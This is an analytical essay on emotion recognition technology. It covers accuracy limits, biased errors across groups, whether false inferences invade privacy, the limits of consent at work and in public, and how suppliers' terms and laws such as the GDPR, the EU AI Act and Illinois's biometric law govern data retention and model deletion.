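Many systems are less accurate than their published figures suggest, even at reproducing human observers' judgements. Depression detectors can score well by recognising voices from their training data, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same flaw in emotion models. The researchers re-ran seven published set-ups on four speech collections, three of which used acted speech. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points when they tested only on speakers who were not in the training data.

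Recognising emotion in a collection the model wasn't trained on is harder still. *SETEAB* (2026) trained its speech model on one of four well-known collections (IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE) and tested it on another. Its average accuracy was 37.53 per cent, the best of the four models compared. All four collections contain acted speech, and MELD comes from the television comedy *Friends*. The result therefore shows how poorly a model transfers from one kind of acting to another, but is little evidence of how well it would recognise a real customer's unscripted irritation.

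Acted expressions are a doubtful guide to ordinary ones. In an older study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions.

*SpEmoC* (2026) reports results for each emotion separately using the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most cases of an emotion and makes few false detections (100 is perfect). A model trained and tested on the MELD collection scored 58.85 overall. It scored 74.08 on neutral speech but only 7.27 on fear and 9.09 on disgust, so the overall figure mostly reflected its success with people showing no particular emotion. On the new SpEmoC collection, the same model's overall score fell to 25.97. Scores do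 not always fall on a different collection, however, as a model trained on a third one, CAER, did better on MELD than on CAER itself.

Tuning can recover much of the lost accuracy. *M4SER* (2025) used 30 per cent of the IEMOCAP recordings to adjust the settings of a model trained on MELD. The model then reached 75.9 per cent accuracy on IEMOCAP, where guessing among the four emotions would give 25 per cent. A vendor could do the same for a client, but would first need labelled recordings of the client's customers or staff.

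### Errors that fall on particular groups

The best-known evidence of racial and gender bias is now old and does not establish how current products perform, but it shows that errors can depend on a person's race or sex rather than occur at random. Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, as Scientific American reported. Face++ rated Black players as angry twice as often as white players. When the expression was ambiguous, Microsoft's service labelled Black players as contemptuous three times as often. In a 2020 study of pictures of members of the US Congress, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues judged that 86 per cent of the men and 91 per cent of the women were smiling. Google's software applied the label "smile" to fewer than 25 per cent of the men and more than 90 per cent of the women.

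Cultures differ partly in how intensely people express emotions. Cowen and colleagues found that Japanese participants expressed joy and disgust, among other emotions, much less intensely than North Americans and Europeans did. A model trained in the United States or Japan therefore did worse in the other country, and improved dramatically after the researchers adjusted for each country's usual intensity. Only 61 people took part in Japan, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The adjustment also reduces privacy, because software must have or infer a person's cultural background to make it.

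Wrong inferences are likely to harm disabled people, though the size of the effect is harder to estimate. A system might score the quiet, monotonous voice of someone with Parkinson's disease as low arousal or lack of interest. Prégent notes that emotion recognition research often starts with the aim of helping people whose conditions make it hard to produce or read expressions. The same people are likely to fare badly when an employer's software compares them with a typical speaker.

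### Can a false inference invade privacy?

The argument that wrong inferences cannot harm privacy starts from a common type of definition, which philosophers call an access account, in which people lose privacy when others gain access to information about them. In Kevin Macnish's version, as Prégent describes it, somebody must actually come to know the information. A false belief is not knowledge, so an employer who wrongly believes that an employee is sad has learned nothing about the employee's feelings.

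One of Prégent's imagined cases helps test this argument. Marie, a senior surgeon in a custody dispute, arrives at the hospital after a bad morning that she intends to keep private. A screen linked to the hospital's emotion monitors reads "Not emotionally ready to proceed". The system locks her authority to sign pre-operative orders and prompts her to attend a well-being debrief, while her colleagues watch in surprise. Prégent stipulates that the system is perfectly accurate, so this is a case of disclosure, in which something true about Marie's private life reaches her workplace against her wishes.

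If the system is wrong and Marie is calm, it has disclosed nothing true about her mood, but she still loses her authority for the morning and her colleagues still see the message. Even a wrong inference does this damage if people believe it. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan makes a similar point about online platforms, asking what might follow if a platform "knows, or thinks it knows, that you have depression" (Hindi, 2025).

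Finally, suppose Marie learns how the monitor works and starts composing her face and voice for it each morning. She bears this burden even if the monitor never produces a score, as long as she believes it might. Sociologists use the term "emotional labour" for managing the feelings one displays as part of a job. In a small interview study of US workers published in 2023, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Andalibi found that emotion AI may enforce employers' demands for such labour, and that workers may also perform it to keep their real feelings private. An agent whose pay depends on sentiment scores has a clear reason both to display the feelings the employer wants and to hide their own.

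There are also signs of this effect outside the workplace. Scientific American reported that job coaches in South Korea often make their clients practise AI interviews. In pilot versions of the study by Cowen and colleagues, some participants said they had suppressed their reactions while a webcam recorded them, so the researchers added an instruction to react expressively. These examples suggest that monitoring can distort the expressions it is meant to read, but they don't measure how much it changes behaviour over months or years.

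The best objection is that all of this is harmful, but the false label is not a *privacy* harm. If a newspaper wrongly reports that someone is bankrupt, it has made a false accusation, and the remedy is a correction. On this view, Marie's complaint about a mistaken score is about accuracy and fairness, and calling it a privacy violation only makes the meaning of "privacy" less clear.

The objection is largely right about the false label itself. If a machine assigned emotions at random and everybody knew it, its labels would reveal nothing and nobody would act on them. But Marie couldn't refute a false emotion score with documents, as she could refute a false report of bankruptcy with bank statements. She would have to describe how she really feels, and perhaps explain the custody dispute, so the error pushes her to disclose what she wanted to keep private.

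Emotion recognition systems produce correct and incorrect labels by the same process, and neither the employer nor the employee can reliably distinguish them. An employer that scores a thousand calls will expose some agents' actual feelings, even if it cannot tell which labels are correct. The error rate affects how many people the system exposes, but it does not justify trying to infer their feelings.

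### Emotional privacy as control over expression

Prégent instead locates the harm in the loss of emotional privacy, which the thesis defines as the ability to manage how easily others can read our emotions. On this account, technology violates a person's moral right to emotional privacy when it defeats that ability. Ordinary leaks do not violate the right. If a colleague notices that Marie looks tense, she can still smile, change the subject or say that she slept badly, and the colleague may revise the impression.

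Prégent's account can count cases as privacy violations that rival theories allow. On some access theories, privacy depends on whether the observer had permission, and Marie's hospital had followed due process. In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) argues that others should not make personal information about us flow unless the flow expresses, and does not conflict with, our deep self. Prégent summarises the deep self as a person's fairly stable intrinsic desires. A dedicated surgeon presumably has a deep desire to keep patients safe, so the alert might meet Menges's condition. For Prégent, it still violates Marie's emotional privacy, because she can no longer choose how to present herself at work. The right is not absolute, however, and a strong enough concern for patients could outweigh it.

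A sceptic could ask why software that infers emotions should be worse than an observant colleague. Jesper Ryberg made a similar argument about street cameras, which he said do nothing essentially different from a person watching from a window. Prégent replies that human perception is tentative, limited and open to negotiation, while a fully functional system would make feelings legible continuously and in one direction. That is a good answer for the imagined technology, but the thesis assumes by definition that such a system is a different practice and no longer an aid to perception. Today's unreliable products may still be aids to perception, in which case the answer would not apply to them.

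Prégent allows that the concept may also apply to systems that only partly work, provided they make feelings easier to read in ways that put pressure on how people express themselves. A worthless system would not do that, but if people wrongly trust it, it can still take away a speaker's power to be believed, even while her actual feelings stay hidden. In another of the thesis's scenarios, a minister apologises on television for a failure that led to a teenager's death, and viewers' phones rate her remorse at 10 per cent. Commentators then discuss the score instead of her reasons. They would do the same if the score were wrong, as long as they trusted it.

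### What better accuracy would change

More accurate software would wrongly label fewer calm employees as angry. If developers also removed the differences in accuracy between groups, fewer people would be harmed because of their race, accent or disability. These changes would resolve most complaints about fairness.

Greater accuracy would make disclosure worse, since more of the scores would be true, and would give managers a better reason to act on them. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, gives examples of what people would lose. A sincere apology from someone who is still irritated may fail if a device displays the irritation. A doctor who hides worry to comfort a patient is providing care, and a polite smile lets two colleagues get through a disagreement. These acts depend on the other person not having a readout of the underlying feeling.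 Prégent concludes that accuracy does not by itself justify using such systems and can, in some settings, be a reason to restrict them.

The likely ways to improve accuracy would also reduce privacy. Developers are combining facial and vocal data with heart rate, skin conductance and even brain activity. Prégent observes that these bodily signals appeal to developers partly because people cannot easily control them. Systems may also improve by learning how each person expresses emotion, which requires more recordings of that person. An employer could then reduce errors only by monitoring its staff more closely and leaving them fewer ways to keep their feelings private.

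## Can people meaningfully consent?

Someone who chooses to wear an emotion monitor and can take it off at any time still controls who can read their feelings. Consent could therefore answer much of the objection to emotion inference, provided that people have a fair idea of what the software will infer and can refuse without serious consequences. Everyone whose voice or face the software analyses must also agree to the analysis as well as the recording.

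### What people know about their own voices

People who ask a voice assistant for tomorrow's weather know that a company will receive the question, but they may not know how much the sound of their voice reveals about them. To measure this awareness, Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues surveyed 683 British internet users aged 18 to 69 in June 2020 for *Personal information inference from voice recordings* (2022). The sample matched the country's distribution of age and sex. Participants watched a video of under two minutes that listed kinds of information software can infer from a voice, then said how aware they had already been of each.

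On average, 67.6 per cent of participants had been "not at all" or only "slightly" aware that software can make such inferences. Almost half (48.2 per cent) had been at least somewhat aware that it can infer age and gender, but only 18.7 per cent had been aware that it can infer physical and mental health. Even among the 120 participants who reported a lot of professional experience in computer science, 49.4 per cent had little or no awareness. Actual awareness in 2020 may have been lower than these figures suggest, because people who have just heard a fact tend to think they already knew it. Awareness may also have grown since then.

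Participants were least aware of the inferences that worried them most. The published averages, on a five-point scale, cover about half the sample. Awareness averaged 2.47 for demographic facts, 2.08 for passing states such as emotion, tiredness and drunkenness, and 1.60 for health and personality. Concern rose from 2.62 for demographic facts to 3.18 for passing states and 3.55 for health and personality.

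Better information changed some people's minds, though probably not many. Half of the sample rated their interest in using a voice assistant both before and after the video, and their average rating fell from 2.47 to 2.11. Among the 151 people who started with at least medium interest, it fell from 3.97 to 3.20. Part of that larger drop may be a statistical artefact, since people selected for a high first rating tend to give a lower second one. The other half of the sample gave a rating only after the video, and their interest was just slightly lower than the first group's before it.

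Overall, 40.7 per cent of participants were quite or very worried about such inferences, and 38.7 per cent were slightly worried or not worried at all. Kröger and colleagues attribute most of the lack of concern to gaps in knowledge. One participant had "no idea how this information could be used to my detriment", and others trusted that the data would be anonymous. Gaps in knowledge explain these responses well, but are a weaker explanation for the participant who called the loss of privacy a "small price to pay" for convenient products and seems to have considered the trade and accepted it.

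In a more recent study, *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, 11 of them students, about what visual language models (AI that interprets images and text together) could infer from their social media videos. Participants talked mainly about location, age, gender and income rather than emotion. One was "dumbfounded" when a model identified their street from a photo of a pigeon.

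In 17 interviews, even people who used AI regularly could not tell what a model had relied on. One suspected it had used location data from their photo album, and another suspected it had combined posts from several platforms. Participants blurred images or chose more carefully what to post, but doubted this would work against a capable system. They were more willing to disclose information when they got a clear benefit and kept control of their data. The sample was too small to show how common these views are.

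People don't need to know how emotion-inference software works to consent to its use, just as patients agree to surgery without knowing how an anaesthetic works. But a surgeon tells patients what the operation is for and what might go wrong. A caller would likewise need to know what the company will infer, who will see it and what they may do with it. No company can give that information about software that does not exist yet. A customer who agreed to a recorded call in 2020 could not have known that a free depression detector would be available in 2026.

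### When refusing costs too much

An employer can ask a call-centre agent to sign a form accepting voice analysis. But at some British call centres, part of agents' pay depends on sentiment scores, so an agent who refuses scoring may have no way to earn that part. Moving to a competitor may not help either, because constant voice recording is now normal in the industry.

A worker's signature on a consent form is weak evidence that they agree to emotion AI, because people who object to it may still sign if they need the job. The 15 workers in *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) saw the technology as a deep violation of their privacy. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues studied US workers who expected either to conform, for instance by performing the emotions their employer wanted, or to refuse, for instance by quitting.

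Job applicants have even less leverage. A company that receives hundreds of applications for one job can easily replace a candidate who declines the video interview.

According to Scientific American, organisations have used or tested emotion-recognition software in classrooms to look for boredom or disruption, though it is unclear how many schools have done so. Pupils cannot walk away, because they have to attend and depend on their teachers for marks. Parents can sign on a child's behalf, but if the only way to refuse is to leave the room, the child misses the lesson.

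Patients may sign whatever forms come with an appointment they need, and may worry that refusing will make them look uncooperative. Kintsugi's depression tool would have made refusal harder, because patients would have seen no sign of it during the call. But unlike employees, patients are dealing with a clinician who has a duty to act in their interest, and some patients want the result.

Consent can be meaningful even when one side has more power. An employee can freely turn down a flu vaccination at work if nobody keeps a list of who came. Whether the employee can refuse freely depends on the consequences of refusing, which depend partly on whether the manager finds out.

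### Passengers, callers and people in the background

Products such as AuthentIQ score the customer and the agent at the same time, so one person's consent cannot cover the call. In the United States, wiretap suits often depend on who agreed to what. Even if both agree, the microphone may pick up a partner or child in the same room. Aalto University's *Your voice gives away valuable personal information* describes this risk to people who are not using a speech service but whose voices are recorded in the background. Private individuals can cause the same problem, as in Kröger and colleagues' example of someone who records a phone conversation and passes it to a third party.

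It is impracticable to ask each person in a crowd for consent. In 2022 Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, began a trial in which cameras photographed passengers passing through ticket barriers. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request. *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports that the stations included London Euston, Glasgow, Leeds and Reading, and that the documents describe a system that could assess whether someone was happy, sad or angry. Network Rail wrote in the documents that this could help to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

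Sources disagree on whether the system ever inferred passengers' emotions. In *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024), Big Brother Watch says the programme covered eight stations, some of which analysed passengers' age, gender and emotions. The Independent's *AI cameras used to detect train passengers’ emotions without them knowing*, an early version of the news story, also presented the emotion analysis as fact. Network Rail then told the PA news agency that no emotion analysis took place. It accepted that the system had sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software to record passengers' gender and age range, and said this part of the programme had ended.

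Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can buy software that can label emotions and never use that function. The documents are good evidence that Network Rail saw a commercial use for passengers' moods, but they do not establish whether it recorded any. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, but it is unclear whether the regulator reached a decision.

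Even the demographic analysis, which nobody disputes, shows why consent is difficult. Staff at a busy terminus cannot stop every passenger to explain facial analysis, so stations usually rely on signs. Network Rail's *Surveillance privacy notice* says that clear signs should name whoever is responsible for the cameras in a station's shops, and that train companies may hold their own surveillance data. Passengers can learn from such a sign whom to complain to, but if every gate has a camera, they can refuse only by not taking the train.

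A register of people who object would not solve this either. The system would have to recognise their faces to leave them out of the analysis, so a passenger who wanted more privacy would have to give Network Rail a facial template. A gate without a camera would avoid the problem.

### From recording to analysis

The rest of the Network Rail trial was about trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. Many passengers would probably accept a camera for those purposes. Measuring satisfaction to sell advertising is a different purpose, but the same cameras can do it, so passengers get no new chance to object.

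Phone calls recorded for one purpose can also be reused to infer emotions. A customer who hears that a company records calls for training or quality may stay on the line because a recording could settle a later dispute. The company can then run emotion software on the recording, as Budapest Bank did in Hungary before the data protection authority fined it. Because the customer agreed to be recorded, it is easy to overlook that they never agreed to the emotion analysis.

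The best evidence on how people judge this kind of reuse comes from Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*. In October 2021, they surveyed 300 US adults chosen to represent the population by sex, age and race. Over the following winter, they surveyed another 385 who were people of colour, were trans or non-binary, or had experienced mental illness. Everyone rated 56 scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). In each scenario, an employer or healthcare provider used records of the person's daily activities and device use to detect their emotional states. The scenarios covered two kinds of data (speech or text, and facial images) and 14 purposes.

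Participants were asked to assume that they had consented to the recording, perhaps on a form, and that nobody else would receive the information unless the scenario said so. Average comfort was still only 32.5 for employers and about 50 for healthcare providers. Because every scenario assumed consent, the study cannot show how much consent raises comfort, but it shows that many people would be uneasy even after consenting.

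Of the factors the researchers measured on the same scale, trust had the strongest association with comfort. In the representative sample, each extra point on a 100-point scale of trust in an employer's handling of sensitive information was associated with 0.54 more points of comfort.

Average comfort was higher in healthcare than at work, but after statistical adjustment, baseline comfort was lower in healthcare (28.9) than at work (36.6). Trust may also explain this reversal. The adjusted baselines appear to describe a respondent who scored zero on every attitude scale, including trust. If so, patients are more comfortable largely because they trust their doctors, and a clinic that lost their trust would lose that advantage.

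Purpose also affected comfort, but less. The table shows how comfort in the representative sample changed with each purpose, compared with the general purpose of giving the employer or provider "insights" into wellbeing. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Purpose of the inference | At work | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people at risk of harming others | +6.4 | (−0.3) |
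| Sharing data with academic researchers | +4.2 | −2.6 |
| Finding people at risk of harming themselves | +3.2 | (−0.3) |
| Inferring the mental health of a group | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders earlier | (+0.6) | +2.2 |
| Inferring the mental health of individuals | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Developing an automated therapy program | (+1.7) | −7.9 |

At work, participants were about six points more comfortable with inferences about a group's mental health than about each individual's. In healthcare, earlier diagnosis of neurological disorders such as dementia was the only purpose that significantly raised comfort. Participants preferred analysis of speech or text to analysis of their faces by 2.7 to 5.4 points. The survey combined speech with text, so it did not measure comfort with analysis of tone of voice alone.

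Comfort differed between groups in no simple pattern, although the average was almost identical in the two samples. In healthcare, Black participants were more comfortable than white participants, by 10.7 points in the representative sample and 6.7 in the second sample. The 44 trans and non-binary participants in the second sample were 15.3 points less comfortable than men. At work, people in treatment for a mental illness were 6.5 points more comfortable than those with no mental illness, but only in the representative sample. A single policy based on average comfort would therefore suit some groups much better than others.

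### Opt-ins, notices, alternatives and bans

A specific opt-in would ask about emotion analysis separately from recording and treat silence as a refusal. A bank could keep a recording in case of disputes, but score the caller's mood only if the caller also agreed to that. This addresses the problem of consent to recording being stretched to cover emotion analysis, and lets people accept one purpose and refuse another, as the survey suggests many would. It does little for an agent whose pay depends on the answer. A long series of such questions would also go mostly unread. One British participant said that customers rarely read privacy policies carefully or fully understand their implications.

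A notice displayed during the analysis reaches people who have forgotten the consent form or never saw one. In the Aalto University article, the researcher Bäckström argues that an interface should communicate how private an interaction is. For example, a meeting program could show an icon to everyone, including those who joined late, while it scores their faces. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to inform people in many such cases. Kröger and colleagues suggest going further by requiring companies to disclose every type of inference they draw or try to draw.

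But a notice helps people refuse only if they have some way to refuse. For an employee who has to stay in the meeting, the icon may even add to the pressure to look composed. It would still be better than secret analysis, because the employee would know what is happening.

A genuine alternative offers the same service, at the same price and with no longer wait, to people who refuse emotion inference. That could mean a phone line without scoring, an interview with a human recruiter, or a ticket gate without a camera. Of the remedies that leave the choice to the individual, this one makes it easiest to refuse, but it is also the most expensive because the organisation has to run two systems.

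The main weakness of relying on consent is that refusing can itself reveal something about a person. If two employees in a team of 30 decline emotion scoring, their manager may wonder what they are hiding. An employer could have an outside body hold the list of who declined, but a manager who sees individual scores will notice whose are missing. Reporting only team averages would help, but it would remove the individual feedback that many employers are paying for.

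A ban on emotion inference would mean that people don't have to refuse it themselves. The case for a ban is strongest where one side has power over the other, because each person who accepts makes those who refuse more conspicuous. Kröger and colleagues argue more broadly that individual privacy choices affect other people and that many people do not understand the risks. They suggest that the law could prohibit certain uses of personal data because of the harm they may cause, even when people have consented.

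One objection to a blanket ban is that it overrides people who want the service. Most of the British patients surveyed by Norbury and colleagues were interested in voice-based monitoring of their mental health. Roemmich and Andalibi describe written answers in which some patients said they had struggled to get clinicians to listen to their mental health concerns, and saw emotion inference as a possible way to have those concerns taken seriously. The comfort ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 points in both settings, so some participants must have been fairly comfortable even at work, where the average was low.

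This is a good argument against banning the technology everywhere, but a weaker one against banning its use by employers and schools. A patient who seeks out voice monitoring benefits personally and can stop. When an employer scores its staff, the employer chooses the purpose and receives the results, and an employee who willingly agrees makes it harder for colleagues to refuse. A ban limited to employers and schools would still let willing workers use the software themselves. A customer service agent, for example, could use it to learn how they sound to customers and keep the scores from the employer.

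## What is kept after the analysis, and for how long?

Someone who agrees to emotion analysis during a call may have no say over the results afterwards. When an insurer's software scores a complaining customer's emotions, five things can remain after the call: the recording, the features or templates extracted from it, the emotion scores, any decisions and notes based on them, and any model that a developer later trains on the call. A company can delete one of these and keep the rest, so a company that promises to delete recordings may still keep the scores.

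### Five things that can outlast a call

The raw recording reveals the most, because it contains the words, the voice and, on video, the face. The business that took the call or ran the interview usually controls the recording and often stores it on a cloud supplier's servers. Deletion is easy if the business knows where every copy is. AWS describes a set-up in which a call centre tags each recording for short or long retention, and the storage system erases it when that period ends.

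Extracted features reveal less than recordings, but how much less depends on the type of feature. Nobody could reconstruct a conversation from 88 averages of pitch, loudness and voice quality, but software might still estimate the speaker's mood or sex from them. A voiceprint can identify the same speaker in other recordings. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that people cannot change a leaked voiceprint the way they can change a password. Either the business or its analysis supplier may hold such data. Deleting a customer's data is simple when the files carry the customer's name, but difficult when a company has removed the names and no longer knows whose data is whose.

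An emotion score records what software inferred about a person on a particular day. The business normally keeps it, and sometimes the supplier does too. Budapest Bank, for example, stored such results for its customers' calls. Deleting the original recording is easy, but copies of the score can remain in spreadsheets or personnel files. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warns that some meeting assistants analyse speaking time, pace and sentiment, which could produce engagement scores and performance ratings for employees.

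An inference can last even longer in decisions and notes. If a manager writes "hostile with customers" in an annual review, later readers may not know that the judgement came from software. The employer, insurer or clinic holds these records and may need them to defend its decision. Deleting them does not restore a lost bonus or reopen a job application. HireVue, a large supplier of video interviews, states in its help page *Data Retention Setting Deletion Policies* that deletion removes a candidate's video, CV and personal details but leaves anonymised data in the employer's reports. This deletion cannot remove notes that a recruiter made elsewhere.

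A trained model usually stays with the supplier. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers and does not store the recordings in it, but the model can still hold information about individuals. The depression detector that Yeh and colleagues tested recognised voices from its training data and repeated the labels it had learned for them. Removing one person's influence from a model is much harder than erasing a file. The surest methods are to retrain the model without that person's recordings or to delete the model. Neither works once a supplier has published the model, as Kintsugi did, because other people have copies.

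### How time changes a recording and a score

If a recording is kept, newer software can later extract more from it. If someone ran Kintsugi's free model on a call from 2020, it would estimate the caller's mental health at the time, and a past episode of depression could still interest an insurer or employer.

Old recordings also become more useful as they accumulate. Software can only compare a caller with strangers if it has one call, but with 24 monthly calls it could look for months when the caller spoke more slowly than usual. This will not always work, since depression detectors often do badly on recordings unlike those they were trained on. But a company that keeps the audio can try again with each new model, while one that kept only the 88 averages can use only models that accept those numbers.

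A stored score is a problem because it remains after the feeling has ended. If an agent sounds angry for 20 seconds in March, a manager reading the file in December sees only "angry". Averaging many such scores can make an agent who was angry on several occasions seem bad-tempered.

Emotion scores can be kept far longer than the video they are inferred from. MorphCast's *Global Policy and Product Supplemental Notices* (2026) states that the company's Zoom add-on holds video frames in memory for less than 100 milliseconds, while emotion scores sent for the meeting's host to see are kept for one year.

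Discarding the frames so quickly protects well against re-analysis of the footage. It also leaves a participant who disputes a score with nothing to check it against, unless someone recorded the meeting separately. A company that wants scores to be open to challenge has to keep the recording for as long as it keeps the score. If it would rather not keep the recording, it would be fairer to delete the score early too.

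Stored data can also leak. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon's camera company Ring of letting any employee or contractor view customers' private videos, and of having poor security that enabled hackers to take control of customers' accounts and cameras. In June 2026, the agency ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit future retention after a breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students, as Mealey's reported in *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

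Neither case was about emotion scores, and it is unclear whether any breach has exposed them. The harm would depend on what leaked. Some companies use voiceprints to verify customers, so a thief might try to use a stolen one for fraud. A leaked depression score would be useless for that, but it could embarrass the person or lead an employer to reject or fire them, even if the score was wrong.

### What suppliers' own terms allow

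How long data are kept often depends on the supplier's standard terms and on which settings its client has changed. The terms differ widely between MorphCast and the three other companies compared here. Hume AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover tools for building and evaluating voice AI. Read AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers a meeting assistant whose "Read Score" rates how positively attendees react and how involved they are. The comparison includes HireVue because it stores interviews, although it does not tell candidates that it infers emotion from them.

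| Supplier and date of terms | Retention | Training on clients' data |
|---|---|---|
| MorphCast for Zoom, 25 March 2026 | Frames under 100 milliseconds; emotion scores one year | No |
| Hume AI, 5 October 2026 | No deletion date in the terms; licence to use the data is perpetual | Yes, unless a signed order differs |
| Read AI, 26 February 2026 | Audio, video and derived data up to two years; longer for paid accounts | Only if the user opts in |
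| HireVue, undated help page | Two years by default if the employer has deletion turned on; otherwise at least as long as the subscription | Candidates' page says recordings serve only for transcription |

Hume AI's terms are the broadest. Clients grant the company a "perpetual, worldwide" licence to use their data to "train, retrain, tune, validate, modify, update, or otherwise improve" its products, and the licence continues after the contract ends. This right to use the data does not mean that Hume AI keeps every recording for ever. Clients must guarantee that they have the necessary consents, and they may not submit health information or other special category data, which European law protects more strictly.

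Other Hume AI documents conflict with those terms. Hume AI's *API Data Usage Policy* (2023) says the company "does not use customer-submitted data for training its own models". An undated help page, Hume AI's *Privacy*, says that the company's conversational voice product stores data and uses anonymised data for training unless the user opts out, but also that the company does not train on data submitted through its API. A signed order takes precedence over the 2026 terms, so a client that wants certainty can have the order state whether its data will be used for training.

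Read AI analyses the faces and speech of everyone in a meeting to produce its Read Score, but leaves out faces for users in the EU and the UK. Its policy sets an upper limit of two years for keeping data, but for paid accounts it keeps data until the customer stops paying or asks for deletion. On the free plan, according to its help page, recordings disappear after 180 days, while report text can last up to two years. A participant might therefore face a written account of a meeting for up to 18 months with no recording to check it against.

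HireVue gives employers and candidates different information. It tells employers on its help page that it will not delete interviews during their subscription, however old, unless they have the deletion setting turned on. On a separate page, it tells candidates that it keeps recordings "for no more than 3 years". Both could be true if contracts or some other process enforce the three-year limit, but candidates have no easy way to find out. HireVue's *Privacy Notice* (2025) excludes candidates' data and refers candidates to the employer.

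AWS may use what a call centre submits to its Amazon Connect service to improve its AI unless the call centre opts out. Callers and candidates usually cannot change such default settings, so a caller who objects would have to persuade the call centre to opt out. Holland & Knight advise organisations to turn off training on sensitive content, restrict who can open the records and set a date for automatic deletion.

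### When the law requires deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed retention period. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, with exceptions for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. The permitted period can therefore differ between a recording and the emotion score derived from it. An insurer may need a call recording for years in case of a dispute. If it uses the score only to help the agent during the call, that purpose ends with the call, and keeping the score for another year would need a separate justification.

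Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when they withdraw consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for processing the data. The right covers inaccurate scores as well as accurate ones, because both relate to an identifiable person. It does not apply where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. How far the right applies to a trained model depends partly on whether personal data remain in the model or someone could extract them.

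Illinois sets a firmer deadline, but for fewer kinds of data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, among other identifiers. As Epstein Becker Green explains, a company that holds these identifiers must have a written retention policy. The company must destroy them once it has fulfilled the purpose of collecting them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. If a customer phones every year, the three-year period restarts with each call, so the company would have to delete the data only once it had fulfilled that purpose.

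An emotion score that cannot identify anyone probably falls outside the Illinois law. A company might therefore have to destroy a caller's voiceprint but be free to keep a note that the caller sounded depressed. It is less clear whether the law covers stored recordings. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, which Barnes & Thornburg describe, Meta argued that the law does not cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used the plaintiff's recordings to identify her. The federal judge refused to end the case on that ground, because the law applies if a company *could* identify the speaker. If other courts agree, a call centre that files recordings under customers' account numbers may have to schedule those recordings for destruction too.

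Colorado also requires companies that collect biometric data to write a retention schedule and deletion guidelines, and California gives residents a right to request deletion, with exceptions. A lawsuit can override a routine deletion schedule anywhere in the United States, because a company must preserve relevant evidence. An agent who sues over a pay cut may therefore need the employer to keep the scores the agent is disputing.

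### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period for logs. It generally classes the emotion recognition systems it permits as high-risk, and such systems must be able to log events automatically. Where the high-risk rules apply, both the provider (the party that develops a system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the party that uses it) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

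If a caller asks a company to erase her data two months after a call, the AI Act's logging duty does not require the company to keep the audio. A log can record when the system ran, which version it used and whether it failed, without the caller's name or score. The two laws are compatible as written, because the AI Act allows a different retention period for logs where other law, particularly data protection law, sets one, and the GDPR allows an organisation to refuse to erase data it has a legal duty to keep.

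The conflict is more likely to come from how companies design their logs. If every entry contains a customer number and an emotion score, the log becomes a second copy of the data the caller wanted erased. If the entries contain neither, an auditor will struggle to find out whether the software wrongly labels one group as angry more often than another. A company could log scores under random codes and destroy the key that links them to customers, which would preserve some of the evidence and expose each caller less. Six months is a minimum, but the GDPR's purpose test limits how much longer companies can keep identifiable entries.

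### Alexa and the deletion of models

In May 2023 the FTC and the US Department of Justice announced a settlement with Amazon over its voice assistant Alexa. According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and even then failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. US law allows online services for children under 13 to keep such data only as long as reasonably necessary. Amazon said it kept the recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition, and the government alleged that the unlawfully kept recordings were valuable for this because children speak differently from adults.

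The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes a July 2023 court order that requires Amazon to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, and to delete voice data on request. According to the FTC's announcement, the order also bans Amazon from using voice data covered by a deletion request to create or improve any data product. Neither announcement mentions deleting models that Amazon had already trained on the recordings.

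In other cases the FTC has gone further and sought the deletion of models derived from the data. Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to a settlement over data illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021 the agency gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model built even partly from data it had illegally gathered from its users, and a year later the company reported that it had done so. The FTC's 2023 order against Ring covered models derived from videos the company had unlawfully reviewed. In December 2023 the FTC proposed that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete the images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them.

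The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, explains in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that a business should not keep profiting from a model built with illegally obtained data. The same remedy, deleting the model, would suit an emotion model trained on calls that a company had no right to keep. It would also remove whatever the model had retained about individual speakers, which deleting the recordings alone would not do.

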